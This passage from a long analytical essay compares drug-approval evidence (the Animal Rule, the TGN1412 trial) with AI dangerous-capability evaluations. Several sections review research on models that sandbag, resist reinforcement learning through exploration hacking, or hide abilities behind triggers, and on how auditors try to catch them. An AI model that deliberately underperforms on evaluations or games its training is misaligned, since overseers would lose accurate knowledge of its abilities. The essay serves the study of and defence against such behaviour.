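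If human survival follows the rabbit curve, this result means that 71.2% of people have at least a 70% chance of surviving, not that the vaccine protects 71% of people. Average survival would then be at least 0.712 × 0.70, or about 50%, even if everybody below the threshold died. The monkey curve gives a minimum of about 65%. If the lower end of the confidence interval had been exactly 40%, the same calculation would have given only 28%. These minimums leave out the benefit of the antibiotics that patients would also be taking and the fact that people below the threshold would have some protection.

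The main animal studies also left a gap, because they tested vaccination before exposure, while patients would receive the vaccine afterwards. FDA's advisers had recommended this design in 2010, partly because it was hard to devise a course of antibiotics that would protect monkeys only partially. Two further rabbit studies addressed this gap by starting antibiotics 6 to 12 hours after exposure. With antibiotics alone, 44% of rabbits survived in one study and 23% in the other. When the vaccine was added, 70% to 100% survived, depending on the vaccine dose. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for BioThrax* cites the same two kinds of evidence, the added survival in rabbits and the link with antibodies.

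The weakest part of the inference is that nobody knows the human threshold. The 70% level was between 0.19 and 0.29 in five later rabbit studies, and 0.24 in the pooled data. Khurana attributes the original figure of 0.56 to the deaths of several rabbits with high antibody levels. FDA had therefore held BioThrax to a higher threshold than the rabbit evidence required. This error was fortunate, because a threshold set too low would have counted people as protected when they were not.

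The thresholds also differ between species. Guinea pigs that received Cyfendus had a 70% chance of survival at antibody levels between 0.06 and 0.08. The antibody test works the same way in any species, but the same reading may not mean the same protection in each. FDA's review of Cyfendus lists the correlate of protection, meaning an immune response that predicts protection, as unknown. Beasley and colleagues point out that a company with a robust correlate could use another route to approval, which would make it ineligible for the Animal Rule. The rule therefore applies only when the last step from animals to people is still uncertain.

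### How much judgement the criteria leave

By late 2026, FDA's *CDER and CBER Animal Rule Approvals* listed 18 products approved under the rule, or 19 if the injected form of the smallpox drug tecovirimat counts separately. The latest approval was in October 2024. Five of the products are for anthrax, four for radiation sickness, three for plague, two for smallpox, two for soman, and one each for cyanide and botulism. Only two were approved in the first nine years. FDA had already approved at least ten of the 18 for some other use, so companies already had some human safety data for them. The list shows that companies can meet the criteria, but it doesn't show how many of the products have worked in an emergency.

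Deciding whether evidence meets the criteria also takes judgment. In 2009 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers about raxibacumab, an antibody that blocks anthrax toxin. In the main studies, 44% of treated rabbits and 64% of treated monkeys survived. The committee voted 16 to 7, with one abstention, that the animal evidence predicted how people would respond. One member said that people on opposite sides often had the same reasons and concerns.

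It was hard to tell whether raxibacumab added anything, largely because doctors would give it with antibiotics, and antibiotics alone had saved nearly all the animals. A statistician on the committee estimated that researchers would need about 400 animals to distinguish 95% survival from 85%, which he thought unrealistic. Timing was also a problem, because the animals showed signs of infection within 24 to 36 hours and were treated then, whereas the victims of the 2001 letters developed symptoms after four to six days. The committee voted 17 to 6 to ask for evidence that the drug improves on antibiotics, and FDA approved the drug in December 2012.

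So the criteria set the questions but don't determine the answers. They are still useful because a company knows beforehand what it has to show, and outsiders can see which step in the argument the experts doubted.

### Testbeds and similar tasks in AI

No law gives AI developers a comparable set of criteria, but researchers have proposed parts of one. One proposal is the testbed evaluation, in which developers try their safety methods on a problem that resembles the real one but is much easier to grade. For example, people may be unable to check whether a model is honest about questions beyond human understanding, but developers can train a model to be honest on questions a child could check and then test whether it stays honest on questions only a specialist could check. To test methods for finding deception, one team can plant a hidden flaw in a model and ask another team to find it.

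A testbed measures how well the developers' tools work, much as engineers test rocket parts in a pressure chamber before a launch. The tools can still succeed for the wrong reason. On one benchmark of planted flaws, a method did well by searching for simple input patterns that triggered the bad behaviour. Most of the planted triggers happened to be simple, but the triggers of real flaws might not be. Developers can reduce this risk by varying everything about the testbed that should not affect the results, for the same reason that researchers test a drug in several species.

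Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose harmless proxy tasks for measuring uplift. They would first check that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks, and only then extend the findings to dangerous tasks that are less similar. They describe each task with 18 numbers covering the thinking it demands, the fields of knowledge it draws on, the resources it needs, and features of the risk, such as whether the harm is reversible. A formula combines the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score, giving more weight to the dimensions experts consider important.

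Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks and estimate how the chance that a proxy is valid rises with its similarity to the target. In the worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire materials that could be misused. Their similarity score is 0.78, which corresponds to an estimated 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

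That 88% is only an illustration, because Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the parameters behind it. The same parameters would give a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68% chance of being valid, so similarity hardly matters in the example. The formula also needs work, because doubling all the weights in the printed version halves the similarity score even though the tasks have not changed. Vaccaro and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point and leave the dimensions and weights for experiments to settle.

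The standard for a valid proxy is also modest. In the main text, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The minimum correlation recommended in the appendix is 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Either threshold might be acceptable for choosing between research designs, but both seem low for a decision about epidemics.

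More fundamentally, the method needs uplift measurements on the target tasks, which researchers can obtain for writing a plan but not for carrying out an attack. They can validate a proxy on tasks increasingly similar to the target, but they have to stop before the dangerous one. Because researchers choose the proxy task for being harmless, it will also differ from the target in the features that make the target dangerous. In the worked example, the potential scale of harm is 0.2 for the proxy and 0.8 for the target. The final step to the dangerous task assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether such differences affect how much a model helps.

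The Animal Rule also has an unverified last step. Its anthrax studies expose animals rather than people to the real threat, while a harmless laboratory task keeps the people and the AI model but replaces the threat. The two kinds of proxy can therefore mislead for different reasons, and a good record for animal studies would not by itself validate harmless tasks.

### What the four criteria would require of AI

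For AI, understanding the mechanism would mean having a tested account of how a model's help leads to harm and how safeguards interrupt that process. Vaccaro and colleagues call for theories of this kind. A model might supply information that people lack, speed up work they could already do, or suggest approaches they would not have considered. No established theory yet shows which of these it mainly does, and the answer affects which proxies are suitable. An exam, for example, is a reasonable proxy only if the model mainly supplies facts.

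Developers already run several kinds of proxy task, which is partly equivalent to testing in several species. But the Animal Rule counts only species expected to respond as humans do, and nobody has shown which proxy tasks show how much a model would help in a real attack. Five exams might also be too similar to provide the evidence that five species would, as five strains of mice would be.

The endpoint criterion is the easiest to meet, at least in part. Researchers can measure whether novices complete real laboratory work with a harmless organism, which is much closer to the feared outcome than exam answers or written plans. Many evaluations still use these easier measures.

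The counterpart of a human dose is perhaps the strength of the safeguards, or how much filtering, monitoring or restricted access would keep the risk acceptable. The anthrax researchers could set a requirement because they had a quantity measurable in both animals and people, and a curve that connected it to deaths. AI developers have no such quantity. Anthropic's notable score of 0.80 on virology tasks and the 10% threshold in the Amazon study are clear cutoffs, but no curve connects either of them to real harm. So two of the four criteria, the mechanism and the dose, have no working counterpart in AI today.

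A bridge for AI would also need frequent updating, because developers replace their models within months, whereas BioThrax has been in use for decades. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past human trials to estimate the relationship, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. This could save a lot of time, but there are few past trials to estimate from. Their table of public evaluations has nine entries, four of which omit the number of participants.

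The requirement to show safety in people fits AI worst. Researchers can study a vaccine's side effects in volunteers, but they cannot test its efficacy against the threat. With a language model, developers can easily test whether it is useful, but they cannot test the catastrophic harm. The ordinary safety trials that support every approval under the Animal Rule therefore have no equivalent for the AI risk that matters most.

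This difference also changes who gains from a bad study. A careless animal study will often fail to show that a company's drug works, and FDA will not approve the drug, whereas a careless capability evaluation will often miss a danger and make the developer's model look safe. An AI version of the rule would need a further criterion requiring evidence that the proxy can detect the danger when it is present. Researchers check this in an anthrax study by giving some animals a placebo, because if those animals all survived, the survival of the vaccinated animals would prove nothing. In an uplift study, researchers could give one group an expert tutor and check that its scores rise. If they do not, a finding that the model made no difference is very weak evidence that the model provides no uplift.

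## The view that developers should bound the worst a model can do

A developer that cannot test for a harm may still be able to show that its model cannot cause it. For example, a model might fail to find the mistake in a written laboratory protocol even after its developer has trained it not to refuse, given it a web browser and trained it on similar protocols. That model is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, where things often go wrong and there is no answer key. This is an inability argument, which AI companies relied on during their first couple of years of testing for dangerous abilities, according to *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a Transformer article from around the start of 2025.

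The argument is attractive because it doesn't require working out how a proxy score translates into deaths. It relies on the claim that the harmful task is harder than the proxy, so any model that could do the harmful task would also pass the proxy.

The argument also needs good elicitation. Evaluators observe the best proxy score they can elicit, but they have to show that the best score the model could reach in use is below the level at which the harm becomes feasible. If that level is 60% and evaluators elicit 45%, the argument holds as long as the model's best score in use is less than 15 points higher than the elicited one. An unelicitable capability, one that the model has but no available method brings out, can make this gap much larger without changing the elicited score.

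### Attackers, and surprises from the model itself

Evaluations can understate what a model will do in two ways, which Redwood Research treats separately. People may get more out of the model than the evaluators did, by writing better prompts, building better tools or training it further. Or the model may do something in use that it did not do under test, because real inputs trigger the behaviour. In both cases evaluators use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. Hired testers stand in for attackers, and a version of the model performing at its best stands in for one that may be holding back.

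To bound what attackers could do with a model, a developer mostly compares their labour and skill with those of its own testers. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use a model, and each is probably more skilled. If somebody publishes a better technique, the contractors can use it too. But no team can discover in advance everything the world's researchers will invent over the next few years. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the test as techniques improve and restrict the model if the results get worse. Once a company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can still repeat the test but can do very little about the result.

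Bounding the model itself is harder. If a model is deliberately underperforming, hiring another 100 contractors may just produce more of the same underperformance.

### Two methods and what each assumes

The cheaper method is to train a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then prompt it as skilfully as possible and give it tools. One such version will do for many different tests. Redwood Research sets out what a developer must assume to trust the results:

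1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform when prompted.
2. Training the model to be helpful removes most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely.

The list would include sandbagging, any leftover aversion to causing harm, and imitating people, which is easier to overlook. If evaluators ask a model to fool a detector that reads its internal activity, it may write what a person would write in reply and never use whatever ability it has to fool the detector. The second assumption is reasonable for habits that show up while developers are training the model to be helpful. Aversion to harm should show up if the training includes some dangerous requests, but sandbagging on one or two strategically important tasks might not.

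Redwood Research suggests three sources of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The model may be unable to think of the strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by smaller models, and it may do better on easy questions than on hard ones, as an honest model would. A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may also produce an odd pattern of scores, while one that sandbags on many has to keep underperforming despite engineers' efforts to make it more useful.

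Bounding the worst a model can do was more reassuring when models could barely reason about deceiving their testers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can now reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation. The models were more able to make such plans than inclined to act on them, but developers can no longer safely assume that a model is unable to think of the strategy.

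The more expensive method is to train the model on the dangerous task, or on something close to it, and then test it on fresh examples. This also rests on three assumptions:

1. A model that would hold back on the test examples also holds back on the training examples.
2. Holding back lowers its score in training.
3. Where holding back lowers the score, training removes it.

The first can fail even when the two sets of examples look alike, because a model may detect that it did not write the demonstrations it is learning to copy. It could then copy them faithfully but still hold back when it writes its own answers. The second fails when human graders can't tell a model's best work from its mediocre work, or when human demonstrations are worse than what the model could do its own way. On one benchmark of AI research, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts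 did, so training them to work like people might make them worse.

The third assumption is the most plausible, since "stop holding back" is a simple change for training to make, but Redwood Research still sees problems with it. Sandbagging on very few examples hardly affects the overall training score, so training may not remove it. A model might also learn from experience over a month of work, and developers could not train that ability directly with short exercises.

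Much depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones that score well. If the model never makes a good attempt, training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids good attempts on purpose in order to influence how training changes it.

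### Worst-case fine-tuning at OpenAI

The most thorough published attempt at an inability argument concerned gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered this inadequate because attackers can retrain a model they have downloaded. They therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

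They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. After one round of training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They also trained it with a web browser to improve at biology, and with a command line to improve at hacking puzzles.

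OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, another of its models, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly equalled o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Even after training aimed at its weakness in finding errors in laboratory protocols, it found fewer than human experts did.

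Retraining barely helped with hacking. No model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which a little extra training in hacking was unlikely to fix. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on correct solutions and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

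According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

This is a fairly convincing bound on what attackers could do in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum, because their training sets were small and their tools basic. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might put it back. Wallace and colleagues found no sign that the filtering had weakened the model, which suggests that an attacker would gain little by reversing it. This may not hold for smaller, specialised models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering the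 training data of protein models did remove the targeted abilities, but that fine-tuning may undo the effect.

The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully addressed five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which was to state clearly what would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

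This is a serious gap, because outsiders could see *e* but not *c*. They had reason to want *c* because the yardstick model, o3, had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so much of the reassurance came from the fourth, on protocol errors. METR's review also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result. With open weights, one such release would be available to every later attacker.

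At least one standard proposed since then treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. The standard, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Developers following it would also set lower warning levels for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights.

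### Models with abilities that researchers have hidden

None of this addresses a model that performs below its ability. To find out whether elicitation recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. They usually train a model to do badly unless its input contains a trigger, such as a password. They measure its true ability with the trigger, and see how much of that ability various elicitation methods recover without it.

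Hofstätter and colleagues used such models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) to compare worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. According to Jang and colleagues' summary of the results, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

A tougher test pits two teams against each other. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes one run by researchers from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. It gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models sandbagged. It had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with it.

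In the first phase, the blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging, and the only model it declared fit for deployment was in fact sandbagging on many tasks. The red team had trained this model to imitate a weaker one, so its mistakes looked honest and its pattern of scores looked ordinary. This weakens the case for treating a normal pattern of scores as evidence of honesty.

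Prompting misled the blue team most. The team tried many prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for suspicious improvements. But some honest models improved more than the broad sandbagger did, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task.

In the second phase, the blue team took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a question, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best. On every task where the team tried this with the broad sandbagger, the model scored higher than it did with its password. The team then corrected its classification of the model.

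The other sandbagger held back only on hacking puzzles, and the team ran out of time before it could train the model on those. Training on other tasks didn't improve the model's performance on the puzzles. The team's confidence that the model was sandbagging on them fell from 75% to 45%, and it wrongly cleared a model it had earlier caught. Redwood Research's hypothetical model that sandbags only on collusion would escape detection in a similar way. After the game, the researchers found that training on one correct hacking demonstration would have raised the model's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training would have done more than remove the sandbagging.

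The blue team finished with two out of five. Training sometimes improved honest models too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and a reference model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on reasoning problems. Training is therefore an unreliable way to catch sandbaggers.

This problem matters much less for an inability argument, which requires an upper bound on what a model can do but not an explanation of why the model was below it. If attackers can train the model, they can get the same gain in capability, so the bound should include it. If only the company can train the model, the bound may be too high, which would lead to some unnecessary precautions.

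Training against refusals did not recover the hidden abilities of either sandbagging model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks fell too. Some earlier studies had more success, possibly because their training examples were closer to the test tasks. Still, the result casts doubt on the less resource-intensive of the two elicitation methods, which starts with this kind of training and then relies on prompts.

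### Reinforcement learning and the OpenAI result

The biology half of OpenAI's study relied on reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could resist such training. They trained versions of a mid-sized open model to underperform in particular contexts, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the models' performance.

On coding problems, the original model passed about 65% of the tests, and the altered one passed about 20% when its trigger was present. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the scores of weakly altered versions but had little effect on strongly altered ones. Jang and colleagues also simulated OpenAI's biology training, with a search tool and questions about hazardous biology. The original model improved, while the altered model improved on ordinary questions but got worse on those marked as part of an evaluation, even though the training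 rewarded correct answers.

When a model picked wrong answers more or less at random, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. A model that followed a rigid rule did not improve, because its attempts varied too little for reinforcement learning to favor the better ones.

Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples quickly undid the resistance. On the biology questions, ten training steps raised accuracy in the evaluation context from 80% to 98%, and about 100 steps were enough for the most resistant coding model.

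There is no evidence that gpt-oss resisted its training, and its biology scores did rise. But rising scores don't rule out partial resistance, in which a model's scores improve and then level off below its real ability. This concern applies less to OpenAI's hacking result. OpenAI also trained on correct solutions there, which is the method that works best on models that deliberately underperform, and gained almost nothing.

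### The missing correct examples

Supervised fine-tuning on the task itself has worked best in these experiments, and a single example may be enough. For a science quiz or a hacking puzzle, evaluators can take an example from a stronger model and check it against the known answer. But a correct example of how to start an epidemic is a method that works, and the only way to be sure it works is to carry it out.

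Evaluators can still train the model on the proxy, which should remove sandbagging there but may not remove it on the real task, as the narrow sandbagger showed. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but someone must judge the results, which raises the same problem. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the tested task for now, but note that open-ended work such as research may have no gold-standard answers to train on.

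One way around this is to train on poor examples. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* used only weaker models as teachers. It first trained a sandbagging model to imitate a weak teacher's answers, then applied reinforcement learning with the same teacher as judge. The imitation stopped the model from holding back, and reinforcement learning could then build on its better attempts. Reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to write wrong answers that convinced the judge.

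The combination recovered between 88% and 99% of the model's true performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. With the weakest teacher, imitation alone had recovered only 40% on mathematics. This is the most encouraging result so far for tasks that evaluators can't do well themselves. But when the model could tell training from real use, recovery with that teacher fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. Such a model can cooperate in training and sandbag again afterwards. The method also assumes that a weak teacher's attempts are at least partly right, and nobody may be able to check this for a dangerous task.

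Other methods use the model's internals and need no correct answers, but their results are mixed. Jang and colleagues added random noise to the part of the model that they had retrained. Moderate noise briefly improved the model's suppressed performance, which revealed the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found similar methods unreliable. Noise raised scores by an average of about 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't, a difference too small and inconsistent to use with confidence. Real evaluators would probably be in the same position as Taylor and colleagues, since they would not know which part of the model to disturb.

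In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), researchers adjusted a sandbagging model's internal activity to match that of an honest version and recovered about as much of its hidden capability as fine-tuning did. Outside an experiment there is usually no honest version to copy, which the researchers list as an open problem. In theory, a model's maker can use cryptographic methods to make some hidden behaviours computationally infeasible to find without their trigger.

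### How the argument fares when models pass

In the Transformer article, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was roughly right about biology and hacking. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert score on its question-and-answer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that July, treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in both fields.

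Passing the proxy doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. The proxy is supposed to be easier than the harm, so a model may pass it and still be unable to help anyone start an epidemic. But the developer can no longer use the proxy to argue that the model can't cause the harm, and has to find another argument. It could make the proxy harder, but harder proxies tend to resemble the harm more closely and run into the legal and ethical limits that made a proxy necessary.

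The other option is to argue from safeguards, which does not require the model to be incapable of harm, and evaluators have changed what they test accordingly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of one model with different protections. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time.

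Inability arguments still work where models are weak. OpenAI judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Developers can also apply the argument to the next threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted security professionals a less restricted hacking model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, after judging it High but below "Critical", the top level of its framework. The Next Web contrasted this release with Astra, which OpenAI was still withholding at the time.

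By late September, Astra was on general release as the first model that OpenAI (2026) had rated Critical for cybersecurity. Critical is the framework's highest level, so there is no higher level that developers could argue a future model is unable to reach. In cybersecurity, inability arguments are now useful mainly for smaller models or for narrower claims, such as that a model cannot break into one particular kind of system.

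### What would show that elicitation gives an upper bound

The part of the question that concerns attackers can be settled by comparing published ceilings with what later teams achieve. Every published ceiling is a prediction that nobody will get more out of the model within a stated time and budget. Anyone has been able to retrain gpt-oss since August 2025, so independent teams could try to beat OpenAI's figures with newer methods and record the difference. They could publish the scores without releasing the retrained models. GPT-4 Turbo's much higher score on software flaws when another team tested it would count as a very bad miss. If later teams rarely gained more than 10 points across many models, a developer could defend a margin somewhat larger than that. Developers would have to publish their danger thresholds beforehand so that they couldn't adjust the margin to fit the result.

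Evidence about models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag, would have to come from harder versions of the auditing game. The hidden ability should be narrow, the model should be able to tell training from use, and the blue team should have no correct examples of the task on which the model underperforms. The final game in Taylor and colleagues' study had only two sandbagging models, both built from the same original model. Even a perfect record on two independent cases leaves failure rates up to 78% plausible at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound below 5% would take 59 successes in a row, and the result would hold only for models made in similar ways.

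Redwood Research thinks fewer cases might be enough if there is a good theoretical reason to expect training to remove sandbagging however it arose. A handful of successes with very different kinds of sandbagger would then be strong support. This argument seems right for tasks where correct examples are available, and where theory and experiment already agree fairly well. It is less persuasive for tasks without correct examples, because experiments on those tasks show that success depends on what the model can recognise about its situation, and sandbagging that arises naturally may differ from sandbagging that researchers train into a model.

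All these tests require knowing the model's true ability, to check how much of it elicitation recovered. An ability that no one has ever seen a model use has no password to unlock it and no known score to compare against. Bounding such an ability would require understanding how the model works well enough to say what it cannot do, as engineers can already say that GPT-2 cannot process audio.

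## The view that uncertain systems may be released in stages, with safeguards and the power to withdraw

A developer that cannot predict how a system will behave can still limit the harm from being wrong by releasing it to a few people first, watching closely, and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Before release, the developer then mainly has to show that it would notice harm soon and could act on it.

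Suppose *n* people a day start using a system, a fraction *p* of them come to harm, and *d* days pass before the developer notices and withdraws it. The system then harms about *n* × *p* × *d* people. Testing before release is meant to estimate *p*. Developers who release a system in stages don't know *p*, so they limit the harm by keeping *n* and *d* small. Researchers do the same when they first try new drugs in people. One such trial failed badly in 2006 because the volunteers were dosed too close together.

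### The Northwick Park trial

TGN1412 was an antibody the company TeGenero was developing to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the T cells that direct much of the immune response. CD28 normally has little effect unless the T cell also gets a clear signal that it has met something foreign, but TGN1412 could activate the cell with hardly any such signal. In rodents the drug favoured regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, so TeGenero expected it to calm the immune system in people too.

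Monkeys had received 50 mg per kilogram of body weight without obvious harm. The first volunteers were to receive 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth as much. TeGenero also planned to run the trial in stages, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Four groups of eight people, each with six on the drug and two on placebo, would be tested at doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg in turn, with at least 14 days of observation between groups.

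On 13 March 2006, the first group in a drug trial received their infusions ten minutes apart at a private trials unit on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six men were given an anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody and two were given placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the six men, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that five had severe headaches within 50 to 90 minutes and all six had back pain within 95. Their blood pressure dropped after about four hours. Twelve hours after his infusion, one man was struggling to breathe even on pure oxygen, and doctors put him on a ventilator and moved him to intensive care. The other five were moved there four hours later. All six had failing kidneys and blood that did not clot properly. They all survived, one after 21 days in intensive care, but Wilkinson (2006),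 in *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*, reported damage so severe that surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes. The two men on placebo had no reaction.

The men had suffered a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many signalling proteins that the body damages its own organs. TeGenero had considered this possibility. The ethics committee had received a letter on the company's headed paper that described the risk as low, "although it cannot be completely excluded", and promised close monitoring. But the blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the results came too late to guide treatment. Neither the regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the short gaps between dosing one volunteer and the next.

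The plan therefore allowed two weeks between doses but only ten minutes between people. Giving all eight infusions took about as long as the first man's symptoms took to appear. A gap of two hours would probably have let staff see that he was ill before dosing the next man, and a gap of a day certainly would have. Five of the six injuries could have been avoided without knowing more about the drug, which is good evidence that the pace of exposure can matter as much as prediction.

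### Why the monkeys misled

The monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that would have indicated a response to the antibody, even though the monkeys had looked like an excellent proxy. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compared the CD28 of 25 monkeys with the human version and found that the outer part of the receptor, where the antibody binds, was identical. The antibody also bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well.

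Scientists needed about six years to work out why the drug caused a storm in people but not in animals, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials* (Emens, Butterfield and colleagues, 2016). The cells responsible were effector memory T cells, which accumulate in the body's tissues after repeated infections. In people these cells keep CD28, the molecule the drug attaches to, but in macaques they lose it as they mature. Laboratory rodents have few such cells because they live in clean rooms. Rodents and monkeys lacked the dangerous response for different reasons, so their agreement was very little evidence that the drug was safe in people.

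Tests on human blood cells had missed the danger too. The drug needs T cells to be receiving a low level of stimulation, which they get in tissue but lose in the bloodstream. Researchers later restored this stimulation by packing the cells densely before the test. This may not be the whole explanation, since *Living in LALA land?* argues that scientists have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different immune cells.

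The one small warning had come from monkeys, in which two signalling proteins, one of them inflammatory, peaked about two hours after the first dose. The Royal Statistical Society criticised TeGenero for planning to measure such proteins in the volunteers at one and four hours, on either side of that peak.

### Two ways to calculate a first dose

TeGenero's calculation started from the highest dose that had not harmed monkeys. The alternative starts from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in a person, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims does both calculations for TGN1412.

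| | From the highest harmless dose | From the smallest active dose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 mg/kg in monkeys | 0.1 micrograms per ml makes human T cells multiply in a dish |
| Conversion to a person | Scaling by body surface area gives 16 mg/kg | In 2.5 litres of plasma this is 0.25 mg, or about 0.003 mg/kg for a 70 kg person |
| Further caution | The usual tenfold margin gives 1.6 mg/kg, and TeGenero used a 160-fold margin | Keeping fewer than 10% of the receptors occupied gives 0.001 mg/kg |
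| First dose | 0.1 mg/kg | 0.001 mg/kg |

The figure for occupied receptors comes from a standard approximation, *C*/(*C* + *K*), where *C* is the drug's concentration and *K* is the concentration at which it would occupy half the receptors. For TGN1412, *K* is 1.88 nanomoles per litre. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg for a 70 kg person, which gives a plasma concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre and an occupancy of about 90%. A hundredth of that dose gives about 9%. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported a measured occupancy of 45% to 80% at the dose the men received, which is lower than the formula predicts but still far above 10%. TeGenero had planned that dose as a cautious first step, but it was already close to producing the drug's full effect.

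TeGenero applied a seemingly generous 160-fold margin to the highest dose that was harmless in monkeys, a figure that reflected how little the drug did in them. If an animal lacks the mechanism of harm, its highest harmless dose is almost no guide to what is safe for people, and no standard margin can correct for that. Sims asks why anyone would "start with the highest dose you think is safe."

The second method would have spared the volunteers, but it would have looked less useful in 2006 than it does now, because it needs a test in which human cells respond and the ordinary blood-cell test showed no response. The 0.1-microgram figure came from the mouse antibody that TeGenero had used to derive TGN1412, and Sims notes that nobody knew how the two compared in strength. Emens and colleagues report that with the later test on densely packed cells, the first dose would have been 200 times lower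 than the one the men received. A low first dose also only postpones the problem, because the trial has to increase the dose until the drug does something. The volunteers' safety then depends on how carefully the staff proceed.

### One volunteer first

After a British government inquiry made 22 recommendations, the Royal Statistical Society examined the timing of doses in more detail. It asked for a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to appear before the next person receives the drug. It found no compelling reason to treat people at the same time apart from speed, cost, convenience and slightly tidier data.

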